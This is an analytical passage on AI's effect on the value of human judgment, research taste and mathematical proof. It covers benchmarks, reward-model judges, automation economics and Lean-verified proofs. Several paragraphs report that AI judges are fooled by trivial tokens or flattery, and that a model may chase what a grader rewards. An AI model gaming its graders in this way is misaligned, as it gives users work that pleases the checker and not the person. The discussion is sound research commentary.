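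Furman thinks AI could not do the job of the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, because the chair spends most of the time briefing the president, testifying to Congress, giving speeches and talking to other economists. He attributes this to the mix of tasks, not to talent or rank. Junior staff at the National Economic Council, which runs meetings and builds coalitions, may be safer from AI than the Council of Economic Advisers' senior economists.

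This is one person's estimate, and many of Furman's former colleagues disliked it. It also concerns work the council has already done. A council with AI might take on far more questions and keep all 35 people busy. If it didn't, and everyone earned the same, the wage bill would fall by 71%, even though the remaining staff did nearly all the work AI couldn't.

Much of the chair's work requires a particular person to be present, which is different from being hard to verify. Congress wants testimony from an official it can question and blame, and would want that even if a computer could confirm every figure. Furman's example is good evidence that people will still have work in such offices, but only part of that work is judgment.

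### What pay leaves out

Pay reflects how scarce a skill is as well as how useful it is. If twice as many people learned to write good staffing plans, planners' pay would probably fall, even though each plan would be as useful to a hospital as before. Licensing rules can raise pay by keeping qualified people out of an occupation.

Pay also varies between employers for reasons that have little to do with the worker. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that a firm's prestige, location and secretive salary bands hide differences in professional judgment, and that online markets for individual tasks price those differences more accurately. Its evidence comes from micro1, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI, so the comparison favors the kind of market micro1 operates in. But the point about ordinary salaries is sound. Two equally good analysts can earn very different amounts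 because one works for a famous bank.

Some valuable checking is unpaid. Gan collected records from ICLR, a machine-learning conference where researchers review one another's papers, generally without pay. The number of reviews rose from 4,764 for the 2019 conference to 75,859 for the 2026 one. As the need for expert judgment grew, the conference kept to about four reviews per paper without raising pay, partly by requiring every submission from 2025 onward to have an author registered as a reviewer. Reviewers' average confidence in their own assessments fell from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale.

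A better test of value would measure how much output changes when a good decision-maker replaces a bad one. Edward Lazear, Kathryn Shaw and Christopher Stanton did this for supervisors in *The Value of Bosses* (2015), using a company's records of how much each worker got done. Replacing a supervisor from the bottom tenth with one from the top tenth raised a team's output by roughly as much as adding a tenth worker to a team of nine. They could measure this effect only because the team's output was easy to count. The same method wouldn't work for a manager who decides what a hospital should try to achieve, because people would first have to agree on how to score the result.

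A widely cited 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), appeared to provide such a measurement for scientists. Toner-Rodgers reported that an AI tool for discovering materials helped some researchers far more than others, mainly because those researchers were better at judging which of its suggestions to pursue. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or research, so the claim that AI makes scientific judgment more valuable needs another source.

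## Whether taste and problem choice can be automated

A simple model of project choice shows when AI should make scientific taste more valuable and when it should make taste unnecessary. Suppose a research group has 100 possible projects and can pursue only one. The projects' true values follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The best of the 100 is worth about 2.5 on average, but nobody knows in advance which project that is.

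The group picks the project that looks best. A project's expected value is r times how good it looks, where r is the correlation between the group's judgments and the true values. The most promising project looks about 2.5 standard deviations better than average, so its expected value is 2.5r, which is 1.5 if r is 0.6. Someone with that much taste picks the better of two random projects about 70% of the time. A group with no taste picks at random and gets zero on average.

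### When trying everything replaces taste

Suppose AI makes execution so cheap that the group can finish several projects, and a reliable check shows how good each result is. The group keeps the best result, whose average value looks like this:

| Projects finished and checked | Picked at random | Picked with r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Ten projects picked at random do about as well as one picked with taste. Once the group can finish all 100 projects, taste adds nothing, because checking them shows which is best anyway.

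Without a check, finishing all 100 helps much less, because the group must still decide which result to rely on, using much the same imperfect judgment as before. Easier execution can even raise the marginal value of taste, meaning that a small rise in r improves the final choice by more. If AI lets the group choose from 1,000 projects instead of ten, the best-looking one appears 3.2 standard deviations above average instead of 1.5. Raising r from 0.6 to 0.7 then adds 0.32 to the expected value instead of 0.15.

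Most real checks are somewhere in between. A check whose correlation with true value is 0.8 gets the group 2.0 from 100 finished projects, and adding the group's own judgment raises that only to 2.1, assuming the two make independent errors. A check whose correlation is only 0.3 gets 0.75 alone and 1.6 with the group's judgment, so the same judgment adds eight times as much as it does with the better check.

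The model leaves out where the 100 projects come from, though thinking of a good question is a large part of problem choice. It also assumes that each project has a true value that everyone would accept. This assumption is reasonable if the goal is to train a language model with less computation, but much less reasonable if the goal is to learn something important about politics.

### Choosing experiments when there is a score

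*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests taste on eight AI research tasks whose results can be checked reliably. In each attempt, one AI model acts as the researcher, designing experiments and interpreting the results, while a second model, the same in every attempt, writes all the code and runs the experiments. The researcher sees a score on practice data after each submission, but the final result comes from hidden test data. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and 120 hours of elapsed time.

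The 24 human experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours, then gave them the same budgets and coding model. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard to beat.

The measure of taste is how little computing a researcher needs to reach a given score. If an expert takes 20 hours of computing and an AI model takes ten, the model has twice the expert's taste. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 times the expert standard, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one task, so the figure covers the other seven. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The comparison also disadvantages the AI, because its figure averages several attempts at each task while the experts' figure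 uses only their best attempt.

In the selection model, this measure is the number of extra tries needed to make up for a given difference in taste. It makes sense only when we can tell from a score that two researchers have reached the same point.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested foresight directly by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments. They measured each error relative to how much scores had been changing from one experiment to the next. Repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because identical experiments give slightly different results. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors.

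The AI's lead is mostly in speed. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months, but their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was luck.

Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 AI submissions and found no newly invented component in them or in the experts' submissions. About 72% of the experts' work combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% modified a known component. The tasks therefore show that AI can choose well among variations on known ideas, and a lot of paid research probably consists of making such choices.

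Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten measurable faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is strong evidence that AI can do such research, but weaker evidence about taste, because agents with a score for each fault can try many methods and keep the winners. The selection model predicts that this will work even for a poor chooser.

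### Choosing proposals when experts are the standard

AI does much worse at predicting which research ideas experts will like. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between paired proposals for AI safety research, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart.

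Other researchers' scores agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it, so general improvement in AI had not raised scores.

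If these percentages applied to random pairs and the labels were always correct, the model's 60% would mean a correlation of about 0.31 between its judgments and the proposals' true quality, and the researcher's 77% would mean a correlation of about 0.75. The model's top choice from 100 proposals would then be, on average, about 0.8 standard deviations better than the average proposal, and the researcher's about 1.9. Both figures are probably too high because the test keeps only pairs with a clear favorite.

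A few biases explain part of Fable 5's low score. In some pairs, both proposals answer the same question, and models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so its 60% overall average implies a score of about 25% on the other 18, well below the 50% expected from guessing. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs.

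### Whether measurability explains the contrast

Claude Opus 5 roughly matched the best experts on four TasteVal tasks but scored near chance on TASTE, so differences between the models in the two studies can't explain the contrast. AI may have good taste where results are measurable and poor taste elsewhere, but the two tests differ in several other ways that could also explain the contrast.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of measurability most directly, by hiding the score on four of their tasks. The models knew a score existed but not how to compute it, and they could not see the practice data that came with the original tasks. Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Hiding the score roughly halved the models' efficiency, although with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance.

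The experts never tried the tasks without a score, and their results might have dropped just as much. The experiment therefore shows that a score probably helps AI, but not that it helps AI more than it helps people. Without a score, the models built their own tests in nearly every attempt. Opus 5 often used public data that resembled what it guessed the hidden data would be, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data and got misleading results. The newer model was better at making a substitute for the missing score, which is also a skill.

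Label noise is another possible explanation, since AI may have little to learn if experts barely agree about which proposals are good. Before discussion, researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, close to chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68% among those who were strongly confident but was still near chance among the rest.

But random noise can't produce a gap between people and AI. If the labels and the other researchers are equally accurate and make independent errors, agreement of 77% means that each is right about 87% of the time, and a model that agrees with 60% of the labels is right about 64% of the time. In that case, noise has shrunk a true gap of 23 points to 17. Shared mistakes or fashions among the researchers are a better alternative explanation. All ten came from one fellowship program and one research center, so they may like the same techniques for reasons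 that have little to do with whether the techniques work.

The researchers also had the advantage of discussing the proposals with each other. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors agreed that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked the proposals over. A commenter calculated that each researcher spent only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. At that pace, their judgments were first impressions, whereas the TasteVal experts spent days on a problem.

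TasteVal and TASTE also test different kinds of choice. *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* separates strategic taste (choosing a problem) from tactical taste (choosing how to approach it). TasteVal gives the researcher a problem, so it tests tactical taste. The proposals in TASTE include both a problem and an approach, so AI might do badly on them because it is worse at choosing problems, whether or not anyone can measure the results.

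Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, assessed the design of a study separately from its importance. They asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics and collected over 260 usable proposals. AI graders and doctoral students then compared these with summaries of highly cited papers by the political scientist Jim Snyder, without knowing who had written which. Both groups judged which design would answer its research question more convincingly and which study would teach people more about something important.

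GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but designs from almost all the leading models released since January 2026 have won more often than they lost. Those models' research questions still mostly lost. This supports the idea that AI is better at tactics than at strategy. It also fits the measurability explanation, because economists and political scientists mostly agree on how to judge whether a study can separate cause from coincidence, but have no similar standards for judging whether a question matters.

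The human graders did not agree consistently about which questions were better, but if they had been guessing, the AI's questions should have won about half the time. Either the AI graders account for much of the AI's loss, or the human graders generally preferred Snyder's kind of question even though they disagreed about particular ones. The comparison also matched questions from a famous researcher's most cited papers, which other researchers had already selected by citing them, against AI questions that nobody had selected.

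*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a different comparison and found nearly the opposite. Six models were given the research literature up to 2025, and over 90,000 of their proposals were compared with what researchers in the same four areas published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions that researchers took but fell far short of matching their concrete approaches. However, matching what people did next is a poor test of quality, because a better approach than the one researchers chose would count as a miss.

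An experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, summarized in MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), separates measurability from problem choice. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' researchers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the agents' poor sense of what was worth publishing and their failure to abandon bad approaches.

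In that study, people had already chosen the problem, so the agents failed at tactics when they had no score to measure their progress. This isn't much evidence, because there were only two papers and the graders had their own answers to the same questions. But together with the hidden-score experiment, it makes measurability a more likely explanation than problem choice alone.

### Turning judgment into a training score

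If missing scores are the obstacle, AI companies can try to create them. Experts write a scoring guide for each task. A hospital's staffing plan, for example, might earn three points for covering night shifts and two for estimating the cost. An AI judge awards the points, and the total is the score used for reinforcement learning. Alternatively, a company can train the judge on people's choices between pairs of answers, without written criteria.

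An AI can learn taste from people whose individual judgments are noisy, because averaging their opinions cancels much of the noise. If four people's ratings of projects each have a correlation of 0.6 with the projects' true quality, and their errors are independent, their average rating has a correlation of 0.83. With ten such people whose correlations are only 0.3, the average reaches 0.71. An AI judge that learns the average can therefore have better taste than any of the people who taught it, even if nobody ever finds out which projects were best. It will still learn any mistakes they share.

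The method has had some success. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) trained models on medical and scientific questions using a checklist written for each question. These models did better than ones trained on an overall grade from an AI judge. In TASTE, showing Fable 5 the researchers' scoring guide, without extra training, raised its agreement with them from 46% to 60%.

AI judges can also be easy to fool. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that judges often marked an answer correct when it consisted of a single colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:", even though they had the right answer to compare it with. In TASTE, swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one of them by up to 25 percentage points. Opus 5's agreement fell from 51% to 35% when Baig and colleagues showed it examples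 of researchers' preferences instead of the guide. Models' explanations suggested that they had picked up crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

Training makes such flaws more serious because it optimizes for whatever the judge rewards. Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with true value, but ten of 1,000 proposals contain flattering phrases that add five standard deviations to their scores. The top-scoring proposal will almost certainly be one of those ten. Its expected true value is 0.9 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.9 if the judge had ignored the flattery. A batch of ten proposals would probably contain no flattery, so a small test could easily miss the problem.

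In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted, and suspects that it aims for what an AI grader would rate highly. One commentator's impression doesn't establish how OpenAI trained the model, but a model trained on a flawed judge would look like this to its users.

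Companies might not need judges if taste learned on measurable work carried over to other work. *TASTE* predicts that companies will build many tests of taste with clear scores and improve quickly on them, but leaves open how far that taste will transfer. It argues that models would probably be much better already if improvement on one hard-to-verify test spread easily to others.

### When data from one task helps with another

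Transfer matters even more in an economic model of how AI learns from ordinary work. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia assume that every task produces data that makes AI better at that task, whether a person or a machine does it. They first consider an economy in which data from one task doesn't improve AI at any other.

How much work AI takes over then depends on s, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and on η (eta), which measures how much extra data improves AI. If η is 0.5, for example, four times as much data makes AI twice as productive. The reasoning is easiest to follow for two tasks that AI already does:

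1. If a task has an amount of data D, AI's productivity at it is D^η.
2. Higher productivity makes the task cheaper, so the economy produces more of it, in proportion to D^(sη).
3. Production creates new data, so the task also gains data in proportion to D^(sη).

Suppose drafting has four times as much data as judgment, and η is 0.5. If s is also 0.5, drafting gains only 1.4 times as much new data as judgment, so its fourfold lead shrinks. If s is 3, drafting gains eight times as much, and its lead grows.

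If s is at or below 1/η, data-poor tasks keep pace with data-rich ones and AI eventually takes over every task. If s is higher, capital can concentrate on a few data-rich tasks, and people keep doing some of the others forever. With η at 0.5, the threshold is 2, well above the estimates of s for labor and capital, so those estimates point toward full automation.

*Data-Driven Automation* reverses the spending formula's conclusion that a low s favors people who supply judgment. In the paper, a low s keeps the economy producing the work AI can't yet do, which creates the data that lets AI learn it. Wages, as a measure of value, then rise at first and level off, whereas they keep growing without limit when s is high enough to leave some tasks to people.

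Farboodi, Koh and Xia then let data from one task help with others. Data from drafting might help with forecasting, for instance, and data from forecasting with planning. If chains of such links connect every task to every other, AI eventually takes over all of them, whatever the values of s and η. Tasks that share a lot of data can become fully automated before weakly connected ones do. AI research that can be scored quickly could be in the first group, and choosing which questions matter could be in the second.

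Full automation takes a long time in the version of the model with fixed capital, where the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. If that share fell in inverse proportion to time and was 10% after ten years, it would reach 1% only after 100. People keep these last tasks because their labor costs less than the computing would, even though AI can do the work. If capital can grow, the model produces explosive growth, but long-run wages still stagnate.

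The model is less convincing for judgment than for drafting because it does not distinguish between records of what people did and records of whether it worked. A hospital that chooses once a year between better rosters and higher pay produces one example a year and never learns what the other choice would have done. AI could copy such decisions from the records of many hospitals, and averaging would remove some of the noise, but copying would not reveal a mistake that all the hospitals had made. That knowledge would have to transfer from other tasks, and the evidence on transfer is too weak to show that it will.

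### Choices people may not want to hand over

Even if AI learns to judge well, people may not let it decide. Hall and Myers suggest that a good research question might be what Imas calls a relational good, something people value because a person made it. If so, AI could never outcompete people just by writing better questions.

Their experiment doesn't test this, because the graders didn't know which questions came from AI. Unless they guessed from the style, a preference for human authors should not have affected their grades. A better test would show different graders the same question, sometimes with a professor's name on it and sometimes with an AI model's.

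The argument is stronger when a choice depends on what the people affected want. Whether a town should build a library or a swimming pool has no correct answer apart from its residents' preferences. Even if an AI system could predict their vote almost perfectly, they might still insist on voting, because a vote lets them change their minds and gives the losing side a reason to accept the result. The selection model doesn't apply here, since taste can't correlate with a true value that doesn't exist until people decide.

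People often let others choose for them. Patients follow doctors' recommendations and savers leave their investments to fund managers, usually because they lack the time and knowledge to choose well. Even when people keep the final say, making the decision may take only a few minutes, in which case they would be paid for only a few minutes of work.

Accountability is another reason to keep a person in charge. A hospital director can lose their job over a bad decision, and an official can lose an election. AI systems can't suffer either consequence. But a director who signs whatever plan the software recommends is just as accountable as one who spends a week studying it. The hospital might still pay a director to take the blame years after the software had taken over the judgment.

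## Mathematics, where finished work can be fully checked

Choosing a mathematical problem takes as much taste as choosing any other research project, but a finished proof is either right or wrong, and a computer can check it. In autumn 2026, AI made many proofs easy to find as well as to check. Mathematics is therefore the clearest test so far of where value goes when neither execution nor checking is scarce.

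There is hardly any market for theorems, so prices can't show which parts of a mathematician's work are most valuable. "Value" here means either what one more proof adds to what people understand or can do (marginal value), or what earns a mathematician a job, a prize or credit for a discovery (reward).

### What Lean checks and what it can't

*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. Lean's main attraction for Taylor is Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked. The user writes a theorem's statement as code, then a proof. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem. If the author skips a step that seems obvious and Lean can't fill it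 in, the kernel rejects the proof. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, adds in *Lean* that users can export a proof and check it with other programs, so they don't have to trust whoever wrote it.

The kernel can't tell whether the statement means what its author intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, and someone might write it in Lean like this:

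for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

In Lean, zero is a natural number, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3, so this statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement but would reject any attempted proof.

That mistake does little harm, because the author can't complete a proof. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. Suppose the author excludes zero but accidentally adds a condition that c is smaller than a. Then a^n alone is bigger than c^n, so the checker accepts a very short proof, and a file called "Fermat's Last Theorem" contains a valid proof of a trivial statement.

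Anyone who knows Lean would spot either mistake in a two-line statement, but some statements are far longer. Buzzard's Xena post describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. AI wrote the roughly 5,600 lines of code that define the terms in the theorem's statement. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

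Buzzard thinks the best evidence that those definitions are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. If one of them described the wrong group, a real simple group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But this argument covers only mistakes that make the theorem false. If the code defined "simple" too narrowly, fewer groups would have to be on the list, and the proof could still pass.

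### 722 papers in one release

In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an internal model on a wide range of open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model tried. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that most problems got a single prompt. OpenAI classified 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted.

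Leech and colleagues estimate that each result used between $100 and $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost the same, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000, not counting model development.

About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena, while Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete certificate at 42%. Code that passes Lean's checks may prove something other than the paper's main claim. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, and Buzzard suspects that the company published before finishing some of the formal proofs.

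OpenAI soon withdrew three papers over a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, but this is weak evidence that Lean prevented errors elsewhere, because the three may share a single mistake and more than half of all the papers had no code. The low number of known errors is more informative. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which is about 2% of the papers if each proof was in a separate paper. Experts had only had four days to read them, so the true error rate could be much higher.

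Errors can also spread from one unchecked paper to another. Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers is whether an algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The model's 62-page solution depends on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either result when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three arguments had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 86%. A complete Lean proof would remove this risk because Lean would check all three.

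Another gap between a paper's claims and what Lean has checked appeared in December. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture holds that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's smooth structure, the structure that makes calculus possible on it. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), Lean accepted OpenAI's proof of a single counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. In six manuscripts, OpenAI makes further claims, including that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

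*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives the clearest measure of this progress as a whole. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI's success was not limited to disproving false conjectures. But counting mentions measures how much attention a problem gets, which may be a poor guide to how much people learn from its solution.

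### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis states that every zero of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, has a real part of exactly ½. The zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof written with Claude.

Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day, using four tests from Buzzard's post:

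1. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it, so Alpöge could not have tailored it to the proof.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was the one in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The last test matters because Lean's own kernel has had a soundness bug, which could let it accept a false proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that nanoda, an independent checker, accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, so an AI tool from the company behind the proof also helped to test it. But the proof was checked by ordinary programs that other people could run themselves, so the result doesn't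 depend on Claude's judgment of the argument.

People needed to read very little of the proof to check it. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, shows that two of the proof's 175,187 files contain the whole claim, and the rest support it. Understanding how the proof works is much harder. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) observed two days after the release that nobody had yet understood it. The map uses a simple classifier to guess each file's field of mathematics, and the result matches a language model's reading only about half the time.

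A shorter version of the proof, with 76,000 lines, appeared on November 25. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that computer checks confirmed both versions. They prove the same theorem with the same certainty, but someone reading one line every ten seconds for 40 hours a week would need about 23 years to read the long version and five weeks to read the short one.

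Shortening a proof is also checkable work, because anyone can count the lines and run the kernel again. The proof's length, one obstacle to understanding it, fell by a factor of more than 200 in five days, much as people who expect the hard-to-check part of work to shrink would predict. But a mathematician might read the proof for five weeks and still be unable to explain why it works, and no program can check that explanation.

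An earlier result from OpenAI's October release shows why the distinction matters for value. The model proved that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues explain that this limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^16, that is about 10^14. The Riemann hypothesis reduces the error to roughly the square root of x, or 10^8. The October theorem was sensational when it came out, but six weeks later a stronger theorem made its statement redundant. Any value the paper still has comes from its method, which includes a new sieve, a technique for filtering numbers.

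### Whether solving problems was ever the goal

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on September 11, presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major problems but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas. Mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until a student could learn them from a textbook. Solutions that arrive quickly and in bulk may skip that process, and the medalists warn that such solutions could "destroy fertile ground".

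Theorems, understanding and trained students are what economists would call joint products, because the same work produces all three. Wool and mutton are another example. If a synthetic fiber makes wool worthless, mutton has to cover the whole cost of raising sheep, so mutton becomes more expensive or farmers keep fewer sheep. In mathematics, the rewards for proving theorems have paid for years of this joint work. If AI supplies the theorems, somebody has to pay for the understanding and training separately. Understanding could then become scarcer and have a higher marginal value without raising anyone's salary.

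Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, compares the medalists' worry to the decline of library shelves. People who went to fetch one book often found a better one beside it, and online search took away that chance.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about age 11 by studying the differences between consecutive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those differences differ by 12, 18 and 24, which in turn differ by 6 each time. He noticed that repeating this process with nth powers always ends at n! (here 3! = 6). This didn't prove Fermat's theorem, but it made later lessons much easier.

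Gowers refused to sign because the declaration treats understanding as the right goal for everyone. Many mathematicians, Gowers included, mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that end. For them, a correct proof from a machine provides at least part of what they wanted. It is hard to measure where a field's value has gone if its members disagree about what they were trying to produce.

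Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a more optimistic reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. Nguyen points out that mathematicians already use theorems whose proofs they haven't fully understood, so relying on verified machine proofs would extend a normal habit. He is right about theorems that people use as finished results. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would turn every result that assumed it into an established theorem, whether or not anyone understood the proof. But a proof that nobody understands gives little help to someone who needs to adapt its argument to another problem.

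Practical uses may also depend on adapting arguments. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expects some to emerge if mathematicians understand the new ideas in all 372. Aaronson adds that people could instead leave AI to understand and apply the ideas. If AI can do that well, a lack of human understanding no longer holds back technology, and the value of that understanding depends on how much people want it for its own sake.

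Early reports differ on how easy the October papers are to understand. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University about a senior colleague who found a paper on a favorite problem so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. But in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognized one of his favorite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems and was "stunned". Both are anecdotes, but they suggest that a proof is worth more to a reader who already knows the ideas behind it.

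For working mathematicians, the steps other than proving already limit the gains. dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, reports that AI often does in minutes what used to take hours, yet raises overall productivity by only about 50%. The remaining time goes to steps such as finding ideas for theorems and reorganizing results to make them clearer, some of which AI is still bad at. A 50% gain means each piece of work takes two-thirds as long as before, so if AI cut some steps to almost nothing and left the others unchanged, the automated steps used to take about a third of the time. Speeding them up further would save almost no time. This is one person's impression, but it fits a low elasticity of substitution between proving and the rest of the work.

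### People chose the problems

In nearly all the famous cases, people had chosen and stated the problem long before AI solved it. Bernhard Riemann published his hypothesis in 1859. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported in August that AI's greatest successes in mathematics had come from problems posed by Paul Erdős. The autumn results therefore provide a lot of evidence about how well AI solves problems but little about how well it chooses them.

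A human-posed problem that remains unsolved after decades of attention is probably interesting, and usually precise enough that people agree on what would solve it. Willison quotes a warning that good open problems are being used up "in a non-renewable fashion" and may become scarce. If so, each good new problem should become more valuable, at least to people who have AI to work on it.

AI can already help to choose from a list of existing problems. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems from a pool of 1,273 by having language models compare pairs of them for importance. ProofAtlas warns that the ranking isn't an expert consensus. Judging which existing problems matter is also a different skill from thinking of a new one worth adding to the list.

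AI does pose smaller problems all the time. A long proof needs thousands of intermediate statements, and somebody has to think of each one. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Choosing useful intermediate steps is real problem choice, but unlike choosing a new field of study, it has a clear test of success, because a good step helps to prove the theorem.

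In a direct experiment, mathematicians would judge unlabeled questions from AI and from people, and researchers would track which ones led to useful work over the next few years. Hall and Myers ran the judging part of such an experiment in political science, and the judges mostly preferred the questions from people. Their result may not hold in mathematics, where it is easier to tell whether a question is precise and still open.

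Some people now design problems so that solutions are easy to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes problems that nobody had solved when Epoch AI set them, but for which a program can confirm any solution. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. A laptop can check a proposed grid in seconds by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, but there are far too many possible grids to try them all.

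Epoch AI sells access to these checking programs, so in this case a precise specification with a reliable check has a market price. But the format leaves out questions whose answers a program can't test, such as which definitions would make a subject simpler.

### What mathematicians reward

Disputes over credit show which parts of the work mathematicians value, because people rarely fight over a contribution that earns nothing. In September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. It is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million reward. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, reports that the agents took 88 hours, but asks what counts as an AI discovery when so much human research came first.

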